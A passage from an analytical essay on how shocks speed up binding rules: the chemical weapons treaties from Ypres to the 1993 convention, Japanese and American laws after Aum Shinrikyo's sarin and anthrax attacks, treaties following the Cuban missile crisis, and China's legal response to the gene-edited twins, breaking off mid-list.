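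The reservations also gave governments a reason to arm. A state that intends to retaliate with gas needs a stock of gas, trained troops and some research into new agents. Rivals who see the stock cannot tell whether it is for retaliation or attack, so they have a reason to build their own. Britain followed this logic before the Protocol existed. In 1920 its Cabinet secretly accepted advice to speed up research at Porton Down, its chemical warfare station, on the grounds that defensive and offensive work were inseparable. By the early 1930s, intelligence reports suggested that almost every signatory was pursuing an offensive capability.

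The League of Nations tried to go further at a disarmament conference that opened in 1932. Its experts worked out how a treaty could define chemical weapons by their purpose, but Germany withdrew in October 1933 and the talks collapsed. This idea was a good part of the eventual solution, and governments did not agree to it until the 1993 convention.

Italy, a party to the Protocol, used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. The attacks became widely known despite Italian denials and led to calls for League sanctions, but they produced no stronger rule on chemical weapons. Renn reports that Japan's armed forces used chemical weapons on more than 2,000 occasions between 1937 and 1945, mainly in China. Japan had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970, so the treaty did not bind it then. Its forces were much more reluctant to use gas against the Americans, who, unlike the Chinese,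 could have retaliated.

Fear of retaliation also seems to have mattered more than law in Europe, where neither side used gas on the battlefield in the Second World War. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to study drenching Germany with poison gas, and dismissed moral objections as absurd. They advised against it on military grounds, including the danger that Germany would gas London in return. No war since 1925 has involved chemical weapons on the scale of 1914 to 1918, as Scientists for Global Responsibility's *The legacy of chemical weapons, a century on from the ban* notes, but the Protocol is only part of the reason.

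The United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975, half a century after its delegates had proposed action on gas. American public opinion had helped produce the text of Article V within weeks, but it was not enough to secure the Senate's consent to the Protocol that followed. The army's Chemical Warfare Service and the industries that supplied it had campaigned against disarmament since the early 1920s. Officials also objected to banning tear gas in war when police used it at home, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam prolonged the argument over what the Protocol covered.

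### Halabja and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Negotiators were already working on a fuller ban when chemical weapons returned to large-scale use in the 1980s. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 committed its parties to continue negotiations on chemical weapons. Progress was slow, mainly because of inspection. A pesticide plant can resemble one that makes nerve agents, so a credible ban would require inspecting ordinary factories as well as military sites. The Soviet government had long regarded such inspections as a cover for spying.

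Iraq began using mustard gas against Iranian troops in 1983, and UN experts confirmed its use of chemical weapons the following year. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol. In April 1984 the United States proposed a draft convention with short-notice inspections, which gave negotiators a detailed text to debate. The UN Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in the war, but Iraq faced no serious penalty and continued to use them.

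On March 16, 1988, Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with gas. Estimates of the death toll usually range from 3,200 to 5,000, and most of the dead were civilians. Renn describes the attack as part of a campaign in which Iraqi forces destroyed around a thousand villages, and says victims received virtually no international aid. The attack also exposed a weakness in the Protocol, which forbids gas "in war". Because the victims were Iraq's own citizens, its government could argue that the treaty did not protect them, even though the town lay in a war zone.

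In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris to discuss chemical weapons. They reaffirmed the Protocol and called for the negotiations in Geneva to conclude soon, but their declaration did not name Iraq. The conference drew high-level political attention and produced a public commitment to finish the treaty, though it did not settle the dispute over inspection.

That dispute had begun to ease before Halabja. In August 1987, seven months before the attack, the Soviet government accepted the principle of mandatory short-notice inspections as part of Mikhail Gorbachev's wider effort to improve relations with the West. In 1990 the two superpowers agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks. A year later President George H.W. Bush dropped the American demand to keep a small stockpile and the right to retaliate with gas. Renn dates a comprehensive consensus to the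 period after the Cold War and connects it to the spread of chemical weapons as a "poor man's nuclear weapon". States with nuclear weapons gave up little by accepting a general ban, and it would disarm weaker rivals.

Chemical companies also had to accept inspection, since officials would enter their plants and might learn trade secrets. Industry representatives from many countries publicly supported a ban at a conference in Canberra in September 1989, and companies helped governments test inspection procedures. Iraq's attacks probably influenced the companies more directly than they influenced Soviet policy. German firms had supplied expertise and technology for Iraq's weapons, knowingly or not. Such scandals threatened the whole industry with tighter export controls, and a treaty with predictable inspections was a tolerable alternative.

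Negotiators completed the text in 1992, and 130 states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention when it opened for signature in Paris in January 1993. The convention forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", which removes the right to retaliate in kind. It requires them to declare and destroy existing stocks, and it set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to inspect military and industrial sites. It entered into force on April 29, 1997, 180 days after the sixty-fifth state ratified it. By then, Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack in Tokyo had given hesitant governments another reason to join.

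### Did Ypres cause the ban?

*Chemical Weapons Use Doctrine in the 20th Century* states the usual view, that the casualties of the First World War led to the Geneva Protocol. The political scientist Richard Price, who wrote *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, begins with the Hague conference of 1899 in an interview for BackStory's radio programme *Rules of Engagement*. He gives considerable weight to contingency and to governments' treatment of the ban as a mark of "civilised" conduct.

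According to the American Legion's *The World's Red Line*, most weapons in the First World War drew special revulsion only when armies used them in certain ways, such as against civilians. Gas was controversial even against soldiers, which the article attributes largely to an existing ban on gas shells in international law. On this view, Ypres shocked people partly because it broke a rule. An essay on the history website Bunk adds later causes, including repeated agreements, "fortunate timing" and, perhaps most important, a tradition of not using the weapons.

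The Washington conference offers a rough test of these explanations, because the same governments considered gas, aircraft and submarines soon after the war. Submarines had sunk merchant ships and aircraft had bombed towns, yet the delegates banned neither. They overruled their experts on gas and adopted a complete ban on its use, and Article V cites existing treaties as well as the "general opinion of the civilized world". The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* likewise calls the Geneva Protocol a direct descendant of the 1899 declaration and Versailles. This supports Price, though the comparison is imperfect because gas had not decided any major battle, so armies may have found it easier to give up than aircraft or submarines.

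The dates also matter, because the same attack can appear to have produced a response in five years or in eighty-two.

| Rule | Entry into force | Time from Ypres | What it forbade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Declaration | September 1900 | 14.6 years before | Shells made solely to spread gas, in wars between parties |
| Versailles, Article 171 | January 1920 | 4.7 years after | Manufacture, import and use by Germany |
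| Central American convention | November 1924 | 9.6 years after | Use in war by its parties |
| Geneva Protocol | February 1928 | 12.8 years after | Use in war between parties; in practice, first use |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | April 1997 | 82 years after | Development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use |

The familiar ten-year gap between Ypres and the Protocol counts only the time to signature. The Protocol, which set only a weak rule, entered into force almost thirteen years after the attack.

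The gas war was probably necessary for the 1925 Protocol, because governments would otherwise have had little reason to write it. The attack at Ypres may not have been necessary, since France and Britain were already considering chemical weapons of their own and another army might well have launched a similar attack within months. In Matejova's terms, Ypres was a trigger because a similar event could have replaced it, but it triggered gas warfare rather than the Protocol. The Protocol responded to more than three years of that warfare and to the fear of gas attacks on cities. It restored a rule that armies had broken during the war, closed the loopholes for cylinders and mixed-purpose shells, and extended the rule to germ weapons and more countries, but it did not require any state to give up its gas weapons.

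The word "trigger" is much harder to defend for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Two world wars, the gas attacks in Ethiopia and China, and the whole of the Cold War separate it from Ypres. Crediting the convention to Ypres would mean setting no limit on response time. Halabja is a more plausible trigger. The response time was just over nine years, and the case fits Birkland's modest claim that shocks accelerate existing trends. A draft existed and the Soviet government had already given way on inspection, so a convention would probably have followed without Halabja, though perhaps later and with less support from industry. A similar attack in 1975 would have been much less likely to produce a convention, because the Soviet Union still refused the inspections that a credible ban required.

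## Aum Shinrikyo's attacks and the rules that followed

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group whose founder, Shoko Asahara, preached that a world war was coming. Between 1990 and 1995, its members tried and failed several times to use biological weapons. They also carried out two attacks with sarin, a nerve agent German chemists developed in the late 1930s, which killed more than twenty people. The case is a useful test of whether shocks end governance lags because the same group tried two kinds of weapon within a few years. People recognised the sarin attack in Tokyo within hours, but nobody recognised the biological attacks. Japan tightened its rules on chemicals within weeks but took twelve years to do the same for pathogens.

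### The attacks

Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999) dates the group's first attempted attack to April 1990, when members tried to release botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, near Japan's parliament. They tried again near the imperial palace in early June 1993, around the time of the crown prince's wedding. Neither attempt seems to have hurt anyone.

A few weeks later Aum tried anthrax. Takahashi, Keim and colleagues (2004), in *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, reconstructed what happened at the group's headquarters in Kameido, in the east of the city. On June 29, 1993, five residents complained of a foul smell from the building, and Aum refused to let officials inside. On July 1 neighbours saw mist coming from the roof, and the local environmental health office received 118 complaints. Officials collected and refrigerated some of the fluid that had settled on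 the walls, but did not test it for microbes because they did not suspect Aum of developing biological weapons. The next morning Asahara gave in to residents' demands and agreed to stop and leave the building. Members later testified that they had wanted to cause an anthrax epidemic, which they believed would start a world war and bring Asahara to power.

On June 27, 1994, members released sarin in Matsumoto, a city in central Japan. They targeted a residence for court staff because Asahara expected the judges to rule against Aum in a property dispute.

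On March 20, 1995, five Aum members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. The trains ran on lines that pass through Kasumigaseki, where many of Japan's ministries have their offices. According to the Japanese Ministry of Justice's *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks (March 20, 1995)*, Asahara wanted to prevent a police raid. He expected one because the media had been reporting since January that Aum might be responsible for earlier crimes.

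Counts of the victims differ, partly because some people died long afterward. Byers (2014), in *Deliberate chemical attack*, gives 12 deaths in Tokyo, the usual figure in early accounts. The Ministry of Justice gives 13, and adds that another victim died in March 2020 after twenty-five years of illness. Injury counts differ mainly because sources define injury differently. The ministry's figure of over 5,800 covers people the government had recognised for compensation by March 2010. The police received 6,226 injury reports, according to *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*. Byers classes only 54 people as severely injured and 980 as moderately affected, so most people in the usual total had milder symptoms or none.

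Casualty figures for Matsumoto vary proportionally even more than those for Tokyo. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack* cites seven deaths and 272 people treated on the day of the attack. The Ministry of Justice, using the same compensation records as for Tokyo, counts eight deaths and about 140 injured. The study of long-term effects puts the number of injured at about 660.

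### Japan's laws on chemicals

Japan enacted a chemical weapons law on April 5, 1995, sixteen days after the subway attack. The *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (Japanese Law Translation, 1995) bans making, possessing or transferring chemical weapons. It also requires a licence to make or use listed chemicals such as sarin, and licence holders must keep records and report any theft to the police.

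Officials could hardly have designed such a licensing system in sixteen days. In *Law on the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, Kuroda (1997) describes the statute as Japan's implementing law for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had opened for signature more than two years before the attack. The attack mainly affected the timetable. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry explains in *Chemical Weapons* that some controls took effect on May 5, before the convention entered into force, to prevent another attack like the one in Tokyo. The convention entered into force in April 1997, so the attack may have brought these controls forward by about two years.

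The attack had more influence on the content of a second statute, which Japanese Law Translation publishes in English as the *Act on Prevention of Bodily Harm by Sarin and Similar Substances*. The Diet passed it on April 19, and its penalties took effect on May 1. It bans making, importing or possessing sarin and similar substances, and anyone who endangers the public by releasing them can receive a life sentence. No treaty required a separate sarin law, and the Diet would have had little reason to write one without Aum.

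The response time for the sarin law was therefore six weeks. The governance lag depends on how one describes the hazard. If the hazard is sarin itself, the lag in Japan was more than half a century. If it is a private group making a nerve agent and killing people with it, the lag was ten months, counted from the first demonstration at Matsumoto.

Japan ratified the convention on September 15, 1995. *Chemical and Biological Weapons*, by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the subway attack raised public awareness and gave "impetus to Japan's early ratification". Ahmed (2025), in *Marking 30 Years since the Tokyo Subway Attack*, claims more broadly that the attack underscored the urgency of adopting the convention. Governments had completed the text before the attack, so this claim could apply to ratification but not to drafting. Japan was only the thirty-eighth state to ratify, and the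 convention needed sixty-five. The remaining twenty-seven ratifications took until the end of October 1996. The attack may have influenced some of them, but the evidence is much stronger for Japan than for any other state.

A stronger reason to connect the attack with the treaty is that the convention would have addressed the gap Aum used. *Tokyo terror and chemical arms control* (1995), published in *Arms Control Today* the month after the attack, pointed out that if the convention had been in force, all 159 signatories would have needed domestic laws that let the authorities act before an attack. Such a law would have given the police a crime to investigate as soon as they had evidence that someone was making sarin, although it would not have stopped Aum by itself, since the group was already willing to commit murder.

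### Japan's attempts to control the group

Japanese officials also treated Aum as a problem of dangerous organisations, but they were slower to address this problem. A court dissolved Aum as a religious corporation, so it lost its legal status and assets, but its members could still meet. Kisala, in *Living in a Post-Aum World*, reports that the Diet also revised the law on religious corporations in the name of preventing another Aum, which affected religious bodies that had no connection to sarin.

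The government then tried to outlaw the group. In July 1996 the Public Security Investigation Agency, part of the Justice Ministry, asked an independent commission to apply the 1952 law against subversive activities. According to Kisala, nobody had tried to use that law against an organisation before. The agency seemed likely to succeed. The Japan Times' *Confessions, cooperation helped Aum evade antisubversive law* (1997) cites a November 1995 poll in which nearly 80 percent of the public supported a ban.

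On January 31, 1997, the commission unanimously refused to ban Aum. The Japan Times' *Commission preserves Aum Shinrikyo from ban* (1997) reports that the request had to meet three conditions. The commission accepted that Aum had a political motive for the Matsumoto attack and had carried it out as a group, but it did not find enough evidence that Aum would attack again in the near future. By then the police had arrested four of the seven remaining fugitives, who said they were tired of running. Aum was also bankrupt and had vacated its facilities. The agency also had a credibility problem because the government had set it up in 1952 to deal with communism, and critics thought it was looking for a new purpose.

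The attack held public attention but did not produce the measure most people wanted. The delay helped Aum because the arrests and bankruptcy that followed the attack weakened the evidence that the group would be dangerous in future. But the refusal was not necessarily a failure of governance, because the law gave the state a severe power, to abolish an organisation, and the commission applied a demanding test to its use.

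Aum then began to recover. By August 1997, it had 26 facilities, about 500 live-in followers and some 5,000 others, and had reopened five regional chapters since the commission's decision, according to The Japan Times' *Aum regaining strength, surveillance operation reveals* (1997). Residents of several towns campaigned against Aum's new premises in 1998 and 1999. In December 1999, almost five years after the subway attack, the Diet passed a law on organisations that have committed "indiscriminate mass murder". The law lets the authorities monitor such groups and inspect their facilities without a warrant, as The Japan Times' *Aum's request to end surveillance is rejected* (2001) explains.

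The 1999 law succeeded where the earlier request had failed partly because it allowed a milder measure, surveillance for up to three years at a time, instead of abolishing the group. The commission ordered surveillance on January 28, 2000, and has renewed the order repeatedly. The security agency's page *Aum Shinrikyo* (PSIA, 2022) records a seventh renewal in January 2021. The law would not have passed without the attack, because its definition of a dangerous group was written to fit Aum. But the local campaigns and the group's recovery better explain why the Diet acted in 1999 rather than 1996.

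### The American response

Aum's influence is harder to isolate in the United States, where officials had several reasons to worry about terrorism in the mid-1990s. On April 19, 1995, thirty days after the Tokyo attack, a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. In May, Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria from a supplier of microbial cultures and received them by mail. Owning them was a crime only if prosecutors could show that he meant to use them as a weapon, and he eventually pleaded guilty to fraud over the order.

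President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 39 on June 21, 1995. It divided responsibility for terrorist attacks among federal agencies and gave the highest priority to dealing with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Tokyo sarin attack explains that priority, since the Oklahoma City bombing used a conventional truck bomb. The directive instructed officials but placed no duties on people who might hold such weapons, so it was not a binding rule in the sense used here.

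The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act followed on April 24, 1996. Clinton's administration had sent Congress a counterterrorism bill in February 1995, before either attack, and the Oklahoma City bombing gave Congress the main reason to pass a law. But the final Act also included provisions that had little to do with a truck bomb. It made it a crime to use chemical weapons and required the health department to regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens. The provision on transfers closely matches the Harris case, in which a supplier could mail plague bacteria to a customer without checking who he was. Aum made it easier to believe that a private group might want such pathogens.

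The resulting regulations, known as the select agent rules, took effect on April 15, 1997. Laboratories had to register with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention before sending or receiving any listed pathogen or toxin. A laboratory that only stored a listed pathogen did not have to register. Congress closed this gap in 2002, after the anthrax letters of 2001.

Aum's influence is clearest in the Defense Against Weapons of Mass Destruction Act of September 1996, which paid for training and equipment so that police, fire and medical services in American cities could respond to chemical and biological attacks. One of its sponsors, Senator Sam Nunn, had led hearings on Aum the previous autumn. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that senior public figures at the time expected terrorists to cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years. Like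 the pandemic laws that Congress passed in 2020, the Act was legally binding but did not prohibit any dangerous activity.

The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention on April 24, 1997, by 74 votes to 26. Clinton had submitted the treaty in November 1993. The Tokyo attack did not bring quick approval, since Senate leaders withdrew the treaty from a planned vote in September 1996, but his administration did use the attack to argue for it. In a White House fact sheet from the attack's second anniversary, reproduced in FAS's *CWC will help in fight against terrorism* (1997), the administration argued that prosecutors would be able to charge someone for merely possessing a chemical weapon. The law at the time required proof of use, or of an attempt, conspiracy or threat to use one. In the same document, Clinton said that Japan's Diet had ratified the convention within a month of the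 attack. Japan dates its ratification to September, so he may have meant the Diet's first legislation.

Opponents replied that a treaty between governments would not stop a cult from making gas in secret. They had a point about the treaty alone, but the White House was arguing for the domestic law that would come with it. Clinton also warned that the convention would take effect on April 29 with or without the United States. The vote came five days before that deadline and more than two years after the attack, which suggests that the deadline mattered more than the anniversary. The ban on possession that the White House had linked to Tokyo was part of the domestic law, which Congress passed in October 1998, three years and seven months after the attack.

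### Why Matsumoto was not enough

An attack with the nerve agent sarin killed people in the Japanese city of Matsumoto nine months before the Tokyo subway attack. It meets the definition of a shock because it was sudden, rare and deadly, and the public learned of it at once. It was also a warning incident for the Tokyo attack, but the Diet passed no law on sarin until after the second attack.

The difference in the attacks' size is part of the explanation. The attack in Matsumoto, a regional city, injured hundreds of people at most, while the Tokyo attack injured thousands and struck the trains that civil servants took to work. But the eight nerve gas deaths in Matsumoto did attract national attention, and investigators identified the chemical as sarin within about a week.

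People did not agree on who had released the gas or why. The police and much of the press suspected a local man who had raised the alarm and whose wife was among the victims. She never recovered, and in 2008 she became the eighth person to die from the attack. If one resident had produced the gas at home, by accident or on purpose, the case was a strange local crime and gave no reason to think that an organisation with money, laboratories and trained chemists was preparing another attack.

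Ushiyama, who studies how Japanese society remembers Aum, draws on a sociological theory in which "carrier groups" such as journalists, victims, officials and intellectuals give an event its public meaning by competing to explain who was to blame and what it represents. The leading explanation of the Matsumoto attack was at first wrong. Reporters began to connect Aum with sarin in January 1995. This better explanation might eventually have produced pressure for a law, but Asahara reacted to the reports by ordering the subway attack.

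The response to the Matsumoto attack therefore stalled at the second step from a shock to a rule, the causal story. The nine months between the attacks also gave parliament little time to pass a law, and Japan was already preparing to implement the convention. The Diet might well have passed the chemical weapons law in 1995 without the Tokyo attack. The sarin law and the early start date are better evidence that the Tokyo attack had an effect that the Matsumoto attack did not.

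### The attack that nobody recognised

The anthrax release in Kameido failed at an earlier step. It was an unnoticed event, a harmful act or near miss that only those responsible recognise at the time. This differs from a near miss that officials keep secret, which the officials can at least learn from. Residents noticed the smell and the mist, but neither they nor the authorities knew it was a biological attack.

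Takahashi and colleagues report that people had largely forgotten the incident until the police investigated Aum after the subway attack. The public did not learn what had happened until Asahara's arraignment in May 1996, almost three years after the release. In November 1999, local authorities agreed to let scientists test the one remaining sample, which contained anthrax bacteria. The same year, researchers telephoned 39 medical facilities near the building and found no cases of anthrax. The failed biological programme also received far less attention from researchers than the chemical attacks, according to *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, published by NTI, a non-profit group that works on weapons of mass destruction.

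Biological attacks may be especially likely to go unnoticed. Sarin makes people ill within minutes, while an infection takes days to appear and, as Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs points out, is hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak. A failed biological attack may leave no patients.

Japan's controls on holding pathogens came much later than its controls on sarin. In December 2006 the Diet amended the infectious diseases law to sort pathogens into four classes. The amendment banned most people from holding the most dangerous class and required permission to hold the next, which includes anthrax and botulinum toxin. The controls took effect in June 2007. The dates below are counted from the subway attack.

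| Country | What the rule controls | In force | Time from the Tokyo attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Making, holding or releasing sarin and similar substances | May 1995 | 6 weeks |
| United States | Sending or receiving listed pathogens | April 1997 | 2 years 1 month |
| United States | Possessing chemical weapons | October 1998 | 3 years 7 months |
| United States | Holding listed pathogens | February 2003 | 7 years 11 months |
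| Japan | Holding listed pathogens | June 2007 | 12 years 2 months |

Japan regulated sarin but not anthrax partly because people had not noticed the anthrax attack. That explains why no rule followed in 1993, but not why none followed in the decade after May 1996, when the attack was in the news. By then it was old, had apparently made nobody seriously ill, and was one charge against a group already notorious for something worse, so its late disclosure did not cause the alarm that a recognised attack would have.

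Japan had banned biological weapons by statute in 1982, when it ratified the Biological Weapons Convention. The statute punished possession of such weapons, limited biological agents to peaceful purposes and let ministers demand reports from people who handled them. Aum's actions in Kameido were therefore probably already illegal. Nobody needed a licence to keep anthrax in a laboratory, however, and this narrower gap was easier to overlook because Japan already had a law on biological weapons.

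The Chemical Weapons Convention also gave Japanese officials more help than the Biological Weapons Convention, because it listed chemicals and required governments to control them. The biological convention had no comparable system. The lists influenced Japan's chemical weapons law, which also covers two toxins from living organisms, ricin and saxitoxin, as Kubo (2013) notes. Both toxins are on the convention's list. Japan did not require a license for botulinum toxin, which Aum had tried to use but which the convention does not list, until the 2006 amendment. Pathogens are also harder to license than sarin, because hospitals and universities keep them for ordinary work.

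The American record is the strongest evidence that visibility alone does not explain the delay. Officials in Washington had the same information about Aum's biological programme, yet they controlled transfers of pathogens eighteen months before they banned private possession of chemical weapons, the reverse of the order in Japan. Harris had exposed a specific gap in American law, and a terrorism bill was already moving through Congress, while the chemical treaty was stalled in the Senate. An earlier biological attack at home does not explain the difference, because Congress did not order the transfer controls until 1996, twelve years after followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella and made about 750 people ill. In each country, the rule that came faster had a legislative vehicle ready and few opponents.

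The subway attack's visibility still mattered, because without the attack the police might not have uncovered the anthrax programme for years. But by 2006 Japanese officials had other reasons to act, including the American anthrax letters and the 2003 SARS outbreak. A government counterterrorism plan had also called for controls on pathogens in December 2004. The amendment is better described as a response to these later events than as a response to Aum that came twelve years late.

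## Events that killed few people: the Cuban missile crisis and the gene-edited births

Aum's anthrax release hurt nobody and led to no rule, but nobody had recognised it as an attack. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and the birth of gene-edited twins in China in 2018 also did little direct harm, but both alarmed people around the world within days, so they are a better test of whether a shock needs victims to produce binding rules. Such rules followed within a year of the crisis and a little over two years after the announcement of the births. However, governments had outlined most of the nuclear agreements before the crisis, and the births led to national laws and no treaty.

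### A near miss that people could see

On October 14, 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy saw the evidence on October 16 and told the public on October 22, when he announced a naval blockade. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy also secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Enemy fire killed one American, the pilot Rudolf Anderson, though other servicemen died in accidents.

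The Cuban missile crisis was sudden and rare, and it showed that enormous harm was possible. Kennedy knew about the missiles six days before the public did, but most of the confrontation was public, so it is reasonable to count the crisis as a shock as well as a near miss.

However, some of the worst danger remained secret. On October 27, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to later accounts, the captain considered firing it, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, argued against it. The story became widely known only in 2002, so the negotiators of 1963 were responding to a crisis that seemed less dangerous than it had been. People could also draw opposite conclusions from what they did know, as they could from the accident at Three Mile Island.

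### The hotline and the test ban

Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to translate, encode and deliver, and Khrushchev broadcast his final acceptance over Radio Moscow to save time. On June 20, 1963, eight months after Kennedy's broadcast, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline", and the agreement took effect the same day. The idea was older than the crisis. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force* traces the preliminary discussions to a 1954 Soviet proposal for safeguards against surprise attack, and notes that American and Soviet drafts of a general disarmament treaty in early 1962 included measures against accidental nuclear war. After the crisis, the governments took one modest measure from these drafts and adopted it separately.

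The crisis revealed that leaders might start a war through delay or misunderstanding. The hotline matches that danger better than any other agreement credited to the crisis. But the hotline agreement only set up equipment and did not restrict what either side could build, deploy or fire.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on August 5, 1963, and it entered into force on October 10, just under a year after the missile crisis and eighteen years after the first nuclear test. It allows underground tests unless they send fallout beyond the testing country's territory (Teaching American History, *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, 1963).

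The campaign for a test ban began after the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on March 1, 1954. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had predicted. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. In April, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a halt to testing. According to Duck of Minerva's *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space*, his proposal steadily gained support among non-nuclear states through the 1950s, encouraged by public opinion around the world.

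The three nuclear powers opened talks in October 1958 and stopped testing for almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the American and British governments proposed two draft treaties, one banning all tests and the other exempting underground tests. The second closely resembled the treaty of 1963, but the Soviet government rejected it.

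The main obstacle to a complete ban was inspection. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on distant instruments, so American officials wanted the right to visit suspicious sites, and Soviet officials regarded such visits as spying. The crisis did not settle this disagreement. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. The Americans eventually reduced their demand to seven, but the two sides got no closer. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests. This ban needed no inspections, because instruments outside a country can detect explosions in the open air. Negotiators in Moscow then finished the text in ten days because, as with the Chernobyl conventions, governments had left out the part they disagreed about.

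Duck of Minerva argues that the nuclear powers were not particularly keen on a test ban and that the crisis made one "possible, even necessary". The claim that they were not keen is well supported, since a draft existed and the talks had been deadlocked for years. The effect of the crisis is harder to establish. Khrushchev accepted the partial ban more than eight months later, by which time his quarrel with China had become public and he had less reason to worry about Chinese objections to a deal with Washington. The crisis probably made both leaders want an agreement they could show to frightened citizens, while the earlier negotiations determined which agreement was available. This fits Birkland's modest view of what shocks can do.

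The treaty's content also fits Castle Bravo better than Cuba, because the ban dealt with fallout from tests, which was not the main fear in October 1962. The response time counted from Castle Bravo was nine years and seven months. The test ban is weak evidence that a near miss can produce a restriction on its own, because an earlier event with victims had already created the movement for that restriction.

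### Two later treaties, and what the crisis left alone

Brazil proposed a nuclear-free zone for Latin America at the United Nations in September 1962, a month before the crisis. The crisis gave Latin American governments a reason to want one, since two outside powers had nearly fought a nuclear war over weapons on an island in their region. In April 1963 the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico declared their support for a treaty. The resulting Treaty of Tlatelolco, signed in Mexico City in 1967, forbids its members to make nuclear weapons or to accept another country's nuclear weapons on their territory. Cuba had done the second of these, so there is a stronger case that the crisis shaped this treaty's content than that it shaped the test ban's. Cuba did not ratify the treaty until 2002.

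The link to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is much weaker. Duck of Minerva presents the treaty as a later result of the common interest the superpowers discovered in the crisis. But the Irish foreign minister, Frank Aiken, had campaigned since 1958 for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and in December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for one. Between the crisis and the treaty, China tested its first bomb, in October 1964, and the superpowers argued for years over whether West Germany could share control of NATO's nuclear weapons. The crisis may have made cooperation easier, but the treaty would have had strong supporters without it.

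| Agreement | What existed before the crisis | In force | Time from Kennedy's broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | American and Soviet draft measures of early 1962 | June 1963 | 8 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | American and British draft of August 1962 | October 1963 | Just under 1 year |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco | Brazilian proposal of September 1962 | April 1969 | 6 years 6 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish resolution of December 1961 | March 1970 | 7 years 4 months |

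None of these agreements reduced the superpowers' arsenals. Teaching American History notes that neither side tried to negotiate a disarmament treaty after the crisis. The American stockpile grew until 1967, and the Soviet stockpile grew for about two decades after that. Some Soviet officials concluded that their country had backed down because it had too few missiles, which gave them a reason to build more. The bargain that ended the crisis consisted of an exchange of letters and a secret promise, and it produced no general rule against stationing missiles close to a rival.

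Underground tests also continued for three more decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Governments did not complete a comprehensive test ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

### A demonstration and the rules it broke

On November 26, 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited (BioEdge, *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*). He presented the work that week at a genome-editing summit in Hong Kong. His team had used CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to change a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. They aimed to make the girls resistant to the virus (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already wash sperm to prevent a father from infecting his child,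 so the experiment met little medical need.

The births demonstrated a technology without causing a disaster, but they may have harmed the children. CRISPR-Cas9 cuts both strands of DNA. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, reports that several studies of embryos found large unintended changes, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome. Any such damage might take years to appear, and the children could pass it on. Lawmakers therefore had to act on a possible harm to a few identifiable people.

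China already had weak rules against what He Jiankui did. Health ministry rules from 2003 barred fertility clinics from manipulating the genes of embryos for reproduction, and ethical guidelines from the same year barred researchers from implanting experimental embryos. Neither made these acts a crime. In December 2015, the organisers of an international scientific summit had declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed with such editing until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. He Jiankui could read this as advice. Several American scientists knew of his plans and did not report him to any authority.

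Prosecutors therefore used an older criminal offence, illegal medical practice. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. It found that he and two colleagues had practised medicine without a licence and forged ethics documents. The conviction complicates the usual account that no law applied to him. But the offence concerned unlicensed treatment, so a licensed fertility doctor who edited embryos might have been much harder to convict.

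### What China changed

China closed this gap in 2021 with provisions in three laws.

- Article 1009 of the Civil Code, in force from January 2021, requires medical and scientific work on human genes and embryos to follow the law, respect ethics and avoid endangering health or the public interest.
- An amendment to the Criminal Law, in force from March 2021, makes it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases.
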